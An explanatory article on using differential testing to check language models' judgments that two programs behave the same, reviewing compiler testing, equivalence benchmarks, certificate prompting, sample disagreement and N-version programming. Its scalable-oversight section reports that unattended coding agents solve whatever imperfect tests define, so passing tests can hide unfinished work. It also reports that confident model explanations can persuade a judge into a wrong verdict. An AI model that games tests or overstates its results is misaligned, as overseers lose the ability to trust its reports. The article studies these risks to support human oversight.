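# Differential testing as a check on language models' judgments about code

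## Functional equivalence and differential testing

Language models now write, translate and review large amounts of code, and much of that work comes with a claim that two programs do the same thing. The claim may be that a tidied-up function still does what it did before, or that a model's bug fix is as good as the one the project's maintainers adopted. Differential testing checks such claims without trusting the model, by running both programs on the same inputs and looking for an input on which they behave differently. Reading both programs closely instead takes time and expertise, and asking a second model produces only another opinion. Compiler engineers were using differential testing in the 1990s.

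### What "the same" means

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they show the same observable behaviour on every valid input, so the term has a definite meaning only once "observable behaviour" and "valid input" are defined. Observable behaviour is whatever the comparison counts as output, such as return values, printed text, errors, or changes to files and data. A valid input is one that the programs should handle. If a function's documentation requires a non-empty list, its behaviour on an empty list doesn't affect equivalence.

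Different kinds of code call for different definitions of equivalence. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses several in its 2,400 pairs of programs, which test whether language models can recognise equivalence. Two programs for graphics processors count as equivalent if they give the same mathematical result, ignoring rounding errors. Short pieces of x86-64 assembly, a low-level processor language, must match only in certain output registers, not elsewhere in memory. The strictest definition applies to C programs from which a compiler has removed useless statements. Each pair of these programs must have identical internal states at every corresponding point that execution can reach. Two programs that add up the same numbers in a different order may well be equivalent by the graphics-processor definition but not by the strictest one.

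No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. It can also be shown directly. Given any program P and input i, one can write a new program that first runs P on i and then returns the square of a number n. The new program is equivalent to a plain squaring function exactly when P halts on i, so an algorithm that always decided equivalence correctly would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

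Equivalence can still be proved for some pairs of programs. The assembly pairs in *EquiBench* came from a superoptimiser, a tool that searches for a better sequence of instructions and then formally verifies that it is equivalent to the original. But such techniques work only in specific domains. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) concluded that any general analysis must be unsound or incomplete, and proposed a heuristic search for an input on which the two programs give different outputs.

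### The missing oracle

A tester can run a program on a million inputs overnight, but checking whether the outputs are right is harder. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's behaviour on a given input is right, and the difficulty of getting one is called the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as a bottleneck that advances in generating inputs have not removed. A few outputs are easy to judge, since a crash is a fault in almost any program. A formal specification would help with the rest, but most projects have none, or have one that no longer matches the code. A person must then work out the expected answer by hand. For a randomly generated test, this usually means following the same tedious steps as the computer, as McKeeman pointed out in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998).

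A second program can serve as the missing oracle. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who used the name pseudo-oracle for an independently written version of a program. They had in mind programs that people write because nobody knows the answer. Let f be the program under test and g the other version. The pseudo-oracle accepts the behaviour on input x if f(x) = g(x) and rejects it otherwise, so nobody has to know the right value. However, two programs with the same mistake will pass. An earlier version of the same program can also serve as g. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe this practice at Google, where engineers run two versions of a system on the same input.

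In a test of equivalence, the reference program sets the standard, and the candidate program is the one whose equivalence is in question. Bugs in the reference program matter less here than in a test of correctness. An old sorting routine with a bug is a poor guide to whether a new one is correct, but if the question is whether the new routine does the same as the old one, the old routine's output on any input is the right answer by definition. McKeeman also had this use in mind. When a company retires an old compiler, it has customers who depend on that compiler's behaviour, so the test should flag every result that has changed, correct or not.

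### Differential testing step by step

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a reference program to compare the candidate against.
2. Generate many valid inputs, usually by machine. The code that does this is the input generator.
3. Run both programs on each input under the same conditions and record what they do. The code and environment for this make up the test harness.
4. Compare the two records.
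5. Report any valid input on which the programs differ. Such an input is a counterexample, and it is most useful in its shortest form.

McKeeman and his colleagues at the computer maker DIGITAL applied the method to C compilers. They wrote a generator that produced random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so the comparisons became interesting only once the generator followed C's grammar and typing rules. The test harness filed a test if the compiler under test crashed or went into an endless loop, but discarded it if a comparison compiler did so, because finding bugs in those compilers was not the goal.

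The harness then shortened each saved test. It had 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, and it kept a change only if the failure remained. Programs of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines, though this often took 10,000 or more compilations. McKeeman accepted this because it used computer time instead of human effort.

Two correct compilers may produce different output because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and gives no meaning to certain operations, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has. To remove these false alarms, the harness reran each differing test with checks around the arithmetic operations and discarded it if a check failed. The method still exposed new bugs every day it was in use at DIGITAL, most of them in the comparison compilers. Several compilers crashed on the harmless expression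 `1 ? 1 : 1/0`, and a declaration with 10,000 nested parentheses crashed an entire server.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, took the approach much further with Csmith, which generates programs that avoid the 191 kinds of behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. They ran each program through several compilers and treated a compiler whose output differed from the others' as probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, but the test would have missed any bug that made all the compilers do so.

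Google now uses the method on XLA:TPU, the compiler that turns machine-learning models into code for the company's own AI chips. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat et al., 2026) describes a test harness that runs alongside a performance tuner. While the tuner tries unusual compiler settings to find faster ones, the harness compares the numbers each setting produces with those from the default setting, within a strict tolerance. Together with AI agents that write further tests and draft repairs, the system has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, with 103 further findings under review. Invalid inputs still cause false alarms. For example, a generated test that starts a sum from a number other than zero breaks a rule that the compiler does not check, and the reference and the compiled code may then disagree although neither is at fault.

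A model may also have written the program under test. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, and how they got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel with it. Carlini's harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a long-established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed the search.

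### An example in Python

The same procedure can be written in a few lines of code. The reference program below removes duplicates from a list and keeps the items in order of first appearance. Suppose a language model has rewritten it as the candidate program and reports that the behaviour is unchanged.

```python
import random

def reference(xs):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))

def candidate(xs):
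    return sorted(set(xs))

for _ in range(1000):
    xs = [random.randint(0, 9) for _ in range(random.randint(0, 6))]
    if reference(xs) != candidate(xs):
        print(xs, reference(xs), candidate(xs))
        break
```

Both functions return `[1, 2]` on `[1, 1, 2]`. They agree on every sorted list of numbers, because the order of first appearance is already ascending. On `[2, 1]`, the reference returns `[2, 1]` and the candidate returns `[1, 2]`. The loop will almost certainly find an input on which they disagree within a few tries, perhaps one such as `[7, 3, 3, 9]`. Deleting items from such an input one at a time, for as long as the functions still disagree, always leaves two numbers with the larger one first.

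Suppose the generator takes its lists from a database that stores numbers in ascending order. The loop could run indefinitely without printing anything. If unsorted lists are valid inputs, this would be a false pass, a verdict of "no difference found" on two programs that do differ. But if every caller of the function sorts its list first, the claim of equivalence does not cover `[2, 1]`, and the two programs are equivalent. They are also equivalent on lists of numbers if the comparison ignores order. Allowing lists that mix numbers and text introduces a new difference. On `[1, "a"]`, the reference returns the list, while the candidate stops with an error because Python cannot sort it.

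Refuting a claim of equivalence is therefore very different from confirming one. Write r for the reference, c for the candidate and V for the set of valid inputs. The claim is that r(x) = c(x) for every x in V. A single x in V with r(x) ≠ c(x) refutes the claim, but testing proves it only if r and c agree on every input in V. This is feasible for a function of a single byte, which has only 256 inputs, but few functions are so small. For deterministic programs that always halt, testing every input in turn will eventually reach any difference that exists. If there is none and V is infinite, the search never ends and so never confirms equivalence.

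Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years using Csmith to try to make a development version of CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs for much of its code, produce wrong output, and found no errors. This is strong evidence that the compiler is reliable, especially since Csmith had found bugs in every other compiler they tested, but only the proofs cover programs that Csmith never generated. A long run of agreeing outputs is stronger evidence of equivalence when the inputs were likely to expose a difference.

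### Model judges and scalable oversight

The usual alternative to running the code is a model judge, a language model that rates or classifies an output, in this case usually a program. A judge is quick and needs no test harness, but it has to infer what the programs would do from their text alone. The best of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 classified only 78% of the program pairs correctly. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about models that write test inputs: a language model predicts text from patterns in its training data rather than executing the program. A judge with access to a computer can run the code, but its verdict then rests on the execution.

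The difference matters for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. AI-written code raises both difficulties, since there is more of it than anyone can read and some of it is too hard for its readers to understand. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

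Many proposals fill the gap with another model's judgement. Developers can train models to criticise other models' code. *LLM Wardens* (2026) lists this approach alongside debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a human judge in a debate assesses the arguments, not the underlying task. If the judge shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, or is persuaded by a confident explanation, it will miss the error. Running both functions on `[2, 1]` avoids this weakness, because the outputs differ no matter what the model wrote in the comments.

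Counterexamples also help a supervisor who is weaker than the system being supervised. Finding one may take great skill, but if the input is valid, the supervisor can check it by running both programs and comparing the results, regardless of who found it or why. The supervisor can therefore require any model that claims two programs differ to supply such an input. A model that claims they are equivalent cannot supply comparable evidence short of a proof, so the supervisor has to search for a counterexample.

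Differential testing still requires someone to choose the reference, the inputs and the behaviour to compare, and if a model makes those choices, its mistakes can carry over into the test. Similarly, in Carlini's experience, unattended agents work on whatever problem the tests define, so an imperfect test leads them to solve the wrong one. Carlini warns that it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

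## How well language models judge equivalence without running the code

Researchers measure how well a model judges equivalence by asking it about pairs of programs whose relationship they know, or think they know. If equivalent and inequivalent pairs are equally common, guessing gets half of them right. Early results were poor. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) found that open models did little better on the SeqCoBench benchmark than simple measures of text similarity. Newer models do much better, but their accuracy varies widely with the kind of pair.

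### Accuracy by type of rewrite

Wei, Li and colleagues generated the program pairs in *EquiBench* automatically, 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent in each of six categories. The table shows the source of the equivalent pairs, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025), which was the best model overall, and the mean accuracy of all 17 models.

| Category | Source of the equivalent pairs | o3-mini | Mean of 17 models |
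|---|---|---|---|
| C | A random program before and after the removal of code that has no effect | 68.8% | 47.9% |
| Graphics-processor code | One calculation, arranged in two ways by a compiler | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| x86-64 assembly | A program and a superoptimiser's verified rewrite | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Python, different algorithms | Two accepted solutions to the same contest problem | 84.2% | 67.3% |
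| Python, renamed variables | A program and a copy with new variable names | 88.2% | 76.4% |
| Python, both changes | Two accepted solutions with new variable names | 83.2% | 67.0% |

Renaming variables leaves a program's structure intact, and most models handled it adequately. The C pairs need closer reasoning. For example, a statement may run only if two pointers hold the same address. If the pointers refer to separate variables, the statement never runs, so deleting it changes nothing. A model has to find the missing statement in C programs that average 541 lines, then work out whether it could ever have run.

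The models had to answer with only yes or no. Wei and colleagues also gave four of them worked examples or asked them to reason step by step before answering, but neither made much difference.

### Judging by appearance

Most of o3-mini's mistakes on graphics-processor code were equivalent programs that it judged inequivalent. It recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. On assembly the figures were 99.5% and 69.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute the missed equivalences to the optimisations, which restructure a program so thoroughly that the two versions look unrelated. The inequivalent graphics-processor pairs came from entirely different calculations, so a model could get them right by judging any two programs that looked different to be inequivalent.

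A small difference can lead a model to call two programs equivalent when they are not. Wei and colleagues took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted a command that makes parallel threads wait for one another. Without that command, one thread can read data before another has finished writing it. The model still called the programs equivalent, and changed its answer only after a hint about the missing command.

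*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) presents CETBench, a benchmark that varies a program's appearance and behaviour separately. The researchers took pairs of Python programs from a programming contest site and applied a chain of one to five random edits to each pair. The seven types of edit include renaming a variable, reordering statements and turning one kind of loop into another, and each type has a harmless form and a breaking form. For example, negating the condition of an if statement is harmless if its two branches are also swapped, but breaks the program otherwise. The researchers ran the edited programs on the contest's test cases and kept a breaking edit only if it made a test fail.

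The table shows how often four of the models were right about the edited pairs.

| Starting pair | Edits | Right answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-5-nano (August 2025) | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical programs | Harmless | Equivalent | 98.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Identical programs | Breaking | Inequivalent | 30.5% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
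| Two different correct solutions | Harmless | Equivalent | 76.9% | 71.8% | 70.7% | 54.8% |
| Two different correct solutions | Breaking | Inequivalent | 39.7% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 92.6% |
| A correct and a wrong solution | Harmless | Inequivalent | 47.6% | 72.2% | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| A correct and a wrong solution | Breaking | Inequivalent | 61.4% | 91.8% | 96.1% | 96.9% |

The small Qwen model missed most of the breaking edits to pairs of identical programs. OpenAI's newer models caught more of them, but when two correct solutions solved a problem in different ways, GPT-5.1 judged only slightly more than half of the pairs equivalent. It did about as badly on these pairs before the harmless edits, so those edits were not the main cause. Its high score on the broken versions of these pairs may partly come from a general tendency to answer no.

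The models' explanations support this reading. Oza and colleagues found that for many correct "no" answers about broken pairs, the model cited a harmless difference between the two algorithms and overlooked the edit that broke the program. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering lowered its accuracy on the broken pairs of different solutions from 77.4% to 47.6%.

Contest solutions in different languages can look even less alike. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) built the PolyHuman benchmark from human-written solutions in C++, Java and Python. For each problem and language, they picked two solutions that passed every test and one that failed. Pairing these solutions gives six kinds of equivalent pair and nine kinds of inequivalent pair, within and across languages. The benchmark covers 5,035 problems,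 and they tested nine models on 500 of them.

OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, did best overall. It recognised 80% of the equivalent Python pairs and 93% of the inequivalent ones. It did about as well across languages, recognising 81–85% of equivalent pairs and 87–93% of inequivalent ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from the same company, recognised 62–64% and 86–92% across languages. Both models over-predict inequivalence, GPT-OSS-20B more so, but several small open models over-predict equivalence. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B called at least 97% of the inequivalent cross-language pairs equivalent.

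On harder problems, o4-mini was less accurate on both equivalent and inequivalent pairs. The share of equivalent pairs that it judged equivalent fell from 83.0% on the easiest problems to 54.2% on the hardest, while the share of inequivalent pairs that it judged equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. It was also more likely to judge two programs equivalent if they had a similar structure, even after Sun and colleagues controlled for difficulty, language and whether the programs were actually equivalent.

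### Errors in the benchmarks

Some of this apparent over-caution is justified, because many pairs labeled equivalent actually behave differently. PolyHuman and the contest categories of *EquiBench* label two programs equivalent if both passed the contest's tests, and those tests miss bugs. *DIFUZZI* (2026), which describes a tool that compares programs by running them on generated inputs, acknowledges the same weakness in its own reference data.

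Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, measured the problem in *EquiBench*. Their system uses Claude Opus 4.6 to propose inputs that might separate two programs and then to predict, without running anything, what each program would do. It makes the two predictions separately so that neither influences the other. The system disagreed with the benchmark on 230 of 1,200 Python pairs. The researchers then ran the programs and, in 216 cases, found an input on which two supposedly equivalent programs gave different outputs. In one pair, both programs add up the decimal digits of a fraction, one using exact long division and the other using floating-point conversion. For the first 16 decimals of 10/3, the first program returns 48, but the second returns 50 because of rounding.

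All the confirmed errors involve pairs with different algorithms. In the category without renamed variables, 111 of the 200 pairs labelled equivalent are not equivalent. A perfect judge would therefore have agreed with at most 289 of the category's 400 labels, or 72%. Since o3-mini scored 84%, at least 48 of its answers marked correct must have been wrong. It may have judged those pairs equivalent only because both programs were attempts at the problem described in the prompt.

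Bad labels explain only some of the models' errors, however. The superoptimiser formally verified the equivalent assembly pairs, yet o3-mini rejected 30% of them. Sun and colleagues examined 72 of o4-mini's persistent errors on PolyHuman by hand. They traced 17 to the benchmark, mostly to problems that allow more than one valid output, and the other 55 to the model.

### Reading a repository and filling in a certificate

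A contest solution is self-contained, but the effect of a patch to a large project depends on code in other files. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) let a model take up to 100 steps to search and read the whole repository, including the tests, before judging whether two patches are equivalent. The model could run small Python scripts of its own to check how the language behaves, but it could not run the project's code or tests.

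Ugare and Chandra call two patches equivalent if every test in the project's test suite gives the same result, pass or fail, with either patch. Running the tests is therefore enough to establish the right answer. This definition is weaker than functional equivalence, because the patches may differ on inputs that no test uses. Kachroo and colleagues examined 331 model-written patches that passed all their tests, so Ugare and Chandra's definition would count each one as equivalent to the official fix. Running the code showed that at least 94 of them behaved differently from the official fix. In one patch to the web framework Django, the function returns the same value as in the official fix, but it clears a cache only for the default database instead of for every database.

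In the standard condition, the model could reason however it liked before answering. In the other, it had to complete a structured certificate with these parts:

1. A statement of what each patch changes and what the relevant tests check.
2. For each test, a prediction of whether it passes with each patch, with a trace through the code as the reason.
3. If the patches differ, a test that gives different results. If they do not, an argument that no such test exists.
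4. A verdict that follows from the definition of equivalence.

The certificate is in ordinary language, so no proof checker can confirm it. It is meant to make the model gather evidence before it decides.

The first experiment used 170 pairs of patches that different AI agents had written for the same bugs. Ugare and Chandra chose hard pairs, including many that looked similar but had different test results. With the certificate, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took nearly three times as many steps. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent pairs but only from 78.6% to 82.9% on inequivalent pairs. These percentages correspond to 100 equivalent and 70 inequivalent pairs, so the certificate cut wrong rejections from 22 to 7 but wrong acceptances only from 15 to 12.

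One pair of patches shows what the certificate can achieve. Both change how Django prints the last two digits of a year before 1000. The first passes the year to a function called `format` with the code `04d`, which is meant to pad it to four digits, and keeps the last two characters. The second divides the year by 100 and prints the remainder as two digits.

Without the certificate, the model reasoned that both patches would give `76` for the year 476, the first patch by shortening `0476`. It concluded that the patches were equivalent.

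This would be right for Python's built-in `format`, but the file that the patches change defines its own function with that name, and Python looks for a name in the file before it looks among the built-in functions. Django's version expects a date and reads `d` as the day of the month. When it receives the number 476, it tries to look up the number's day and stops with an error. The certificate required the model to trace the call to its definition, and the model found the problem. Running the first patch on any date would also have exposed it, because a year is always a plain number.

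A second experiment used 200 patches, half of them correct, written by an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The models being tested compared each patch with the official fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93.0% with the certificate, up from 87.0% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 91.5%, up from 84.5%. Opus scored 86.0% when it saw only the bug report and the two patches, so exploring the repository without the certificate had added only one percentage point. A simple measure of text similarity scored 73%, though only with a threshold that Ugare and Chandra had tuned on the same 200 patches. The bugs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. This could inflate all of the models' scores, but it is less likely to explain the gain from the certificate.

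### Recurring errors

Ugare and Chandra found three main causes for the errors that remained in the second experiment. One was that the model sometimes assumed what a function would do instead of following the code all the way through, despite being told to trace it. Sun and colleagues found this to be the most common failure on PolyHuman, where 21 of the 55 genuine errors came from missing details such as how a variable changes inside a loop. In one case, the model saw that two programs both collected the prime factors of a number but overlooked that only one divided out each factor as it went, so it could find a leftover factor that the other missed.

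Other errors came from guessing what library code does from its name when its source code was not in the repository. Models can also be wrong about standard functions. One PolyHuman program searches a sorted list with `binarySearch`, which may return any matching position if the list contains duplicates, but the model's answer relied on it returning a particular one. Misunderstandings of the language or its built-in functions caused 11 of the 55 errors.

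The third cause is that the model found a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that it would not affect any test. More careful reading helps less here than with the other causes. Ugare and Chandra's definition makes this mistake easy, because many real differences leave the test results unchanged, and the model has to predict which ones will change them.

### What a verdict is worth to a supervisor

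Models from 2026 appear to do better. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, asked models to spot faulty refactorings (rewrites meant to preserve behaviour) in Java programs. GPT-OSS-20B was right in 80.5% of cases, GPT-5.4 was right in 93.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored higher than both. The newest models in any of these studies date from the first half of 2026, and later ones probably make fewer mistakes.

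A judge with high accuracy can still give many wrong verdicts. Suppose a supervisor uses a judge to check 1,000 rewrites, 100 of which change the program's behaviour, and the judge has the same error rates as Claude Opus 4.5 with the certificate on the 170 hard pairs. The judge catches about 83 of the 100 and approves the other 17. It also rejects 63 of the 900 harmless rewrites. About 2% of its approvals and 43% of its rejections are therefore wrong. If half of the rewrites change behaviour, about 16% of its approvals are wrong. A supervisor who sees only the verdicts can't tell which case applies.

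Error rates also depend on the code. If other judges resemble o4-mini, they are least reliable on difficult programs, where a supervisor most needs help. A favourable score may also cover only one kind of error. *Functional Entropy* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort programs into groups that it judged equivalent, then checked the groups by execution. In over 93% of groups with more than one member, all the programs behaved the same. This suggests that wrong acceptances were rare, but it doesn't rule out many wrong rejections, because a judge that rejected nearly everything could get the same result. Kachroo and colleagues' evidence on patches doesn't yet cover wrong acceptances. Execution confirmed 94 of the 109 differences that their system reported, but they have not yet checked the 222 patches on which it reported none.

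Asking a model the same question several times exposes some of its unreliable verdicts. When Sun and colleagues asked o4-mini about 900 pairs three times each, its answers varied on 18% of them, which would warn a supervisor not to rely on those verdicts. But it was wrong at least two times out of three on 81 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash corrected many of these mistakes, although both agreed with o4-mini's wrong answer on 24 of the 81. Some of those 24 may be errors in the benchmark, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

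A supervisor who also sees the certificate can run any test listed there as separating the patches. An approval gives the supervisor no such test to run, and its certificate will omit any execution path that the model missed. In a separate test of questions about code, Opus 4.5 carefully traced five functions and concluded that a safety check was necessary. It had missed that another part of the program already handled the problem, and its detailed explanation made the wrong answer more convincing.

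## Choosing the program to compare against

A differential test can find only the errors that the candidate program and the reference program do not share, so what a clean result shows depends on the reference. The best reference is the program whose behaviour the candidate should reproduce. If there is no such program, a tester can use a trusted one that someone else wrote for the same job. If neither exists, a language model can write several programs for the task, and the tester can compare them with one another.

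### The original program

Refactoring, translation and optimisation all start from a program that already runs, and its behaviour, including any bugs, is the standard for the new version. Refactoring is the simplest case, since both programs usually take the same inputs and return the same kinds of value. In a translation, the tester must also decide which values correspond. Python's integers can grow without limit, but adding 1 to the largest 32-bit integer in Java gives a large negative number. A line-by-line translation from Python to Java can therefore differ from the original on large numbers, which matters only if those numbers are valid inputs.

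When a program is an optimised version of another, the original may be too slow to run on the large inputs the new version is meant to handle, so the comparison has to use smaller ones. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, suggest asking a model for faster variants and accepting one only if it matches the reference on every test and finishes in time.

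The original program is the wrong reference for inputs on which the new program should behave differently. After a bug fix, the original is still a good reference for inputs the bug did not affect, but the affected inputs need a different reference, such as the program with the project's official patch applied.

### A trusted independent implementation

A new program has no earlier version to compare against, but someone may already have written another program to the same specification, such as another compiler for the same language. The other program's output is evidence of the right answer but does not define it. If the two programs give different answers where the specification allows only one, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester has to find out which.

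A match is stronger evidence when the other program is more reliable and more independent of the candidate. *A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess*, a 2026 post by a tester who looks for differences between implementations of the same blockchain protocol, points out that two programs based on the same misreading of an ambiguous specification will pass every comparison. The post recommends building in independence, for example by deriving one check from the written specification and another from code. This is harder when a language model wrote the candidate, because the model may have seen the other program during training and learned its mistakes.

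### Comparing samples from one model

Much new code has neither kind of reference, but a tester can still ask a model for the same program several times and compare the results. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) worked out what disagreement between the results proves in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*.

Take a task with exactly one right output f\*(x) for every valid input x. Draw a program P from the model and an input X from an input generator. The pointwise error is the probability that the program is wrong on that input:

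E = Pr[P(X) ≠ f\*(X)]

Now draw two programs independently, P₁ and P₂, and run both on the same input. The pointwise incoherence is the probability that they disagree:

I = Pr[P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X)]

Measuring E requires the right answers, but measuring I requires only running the programs. The two quantities obey the inequality I ≤ 2E.

If two programs give different outputs on x, at most one of the outputs can equal f\*(x), so at least one program is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore at most the probability that P₁ or P₂ is wrong. By the union bound, that probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that each program is wrong. Both programs come from the same model, so each is wrong with probability E, and I ≤ E + E = 2E.

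So E is at least I/2. For example, if pairs of samples disagree 20% of the time, the samples are wrong at least 10% of the time. If any two samples really disagree, the model makes some errors on the task, which is why Valentin and colleagues say the method has no false positives.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two benchmarks of short Python tasks, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164). Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a fuzzer made 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs. They called a task faulty if they observed any wrong output, and counted the fault as detected if they also observed a disagreement between the programs. The table shows averages over the models, except for the last row.

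| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks detected | 69% | 66% |
| Mean error on all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Mean error on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |
| Rank correlation between the two orderings of models | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The last row gives the correlation between two rankings of the models, one by how many tasks showed no error and the other by how many showed no disagreement. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Disagreement can thus indicate fairly well which models write better code on such tasks, without any reference solutions.

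Adding programs helped more than adding inputs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty 81%. Increasing the inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection only from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, also produced more varied programs and exposed more errors.

The guarantee depends on each input having one correct, deterministic answer. If a task asks for any shortest route between two points, two correct programs may return different routes, and their disagreement would be a false alarm. Ravuri and Amarasinghe set aside 7 of 219 programming contest problems because those 7 allowed several valid outputs. To keep such a problem, a tester needs a comparison that treats all valid answers as equal.

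### Errors that the samples share

Agreement proves much less than disagreement, because the inequality puts no upper limit on E. Suppose 30% of a model's samples make the same error on every input, and the other 70% are right. Then E = 0.3. Two samples disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which can happen in either order, so I = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If every sample makes the error, E = 1 but I = 0.

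The next table extends the calculation and compares it with the case in which no two wrong samples ever give the same output.

| Error E | I if all wrong outputs are identical | I if all wrong outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If all the wrong samples make the same error, incoherence is the same whether 30% or 70% of the samples are wrong. Once more than half are wrong, incoherence falls as more samples make the error.

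For example, Python's built-in `round` turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one. If a task requires halves to round up and every sample calls `round`, all the samples return 2 for 2.5. Testing them against one another on more inputs will never expose the mistake.

Strong models may be especially prone to such agreement. In the extended version of *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), disagreement between samples exposed 94% of the faulty MBPP tasks and 92% of the faulty HumanEval tasks for a small Llama 3 model from Meta, but only 40% and 28% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On HumanEval, the small model's mean error was 21% overall and 3% on tasks where its samples agreed. Sonnet's mean error fell only from 6.1% to 5.3%, so agreement added little reason to trust its code.

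This is probably because a strong model makes few random slips, so most of its remaining errors are ones it makes every time. Some apparent errors may also come from the benchmarks. If a reference solution is wrong or a task is ambiguous, correct samples will agree with one another and still be marked wrong.

### Programs written by different people

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Airbus used a two-program variant to control the wing slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and the system disconnected automatically if the outputs differed too much. Some advocates also proposed testing safety-critical software by comparing two versions on many inputs. All these uses depend on separately written programs rarely failing in the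 same way.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already undergone several million tests in an earlier project.

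The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. However, at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been below 130.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it changed some borderline results at the task's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. In their preliminary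 analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

Knight and Leveson acknowledge that they would not have noticed a fault in all 28 programs, including the gold one, though such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

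*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Its 69 attempts used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, in 81 the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

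Most of the faulty programs had the same geometric error. The specification requires a program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

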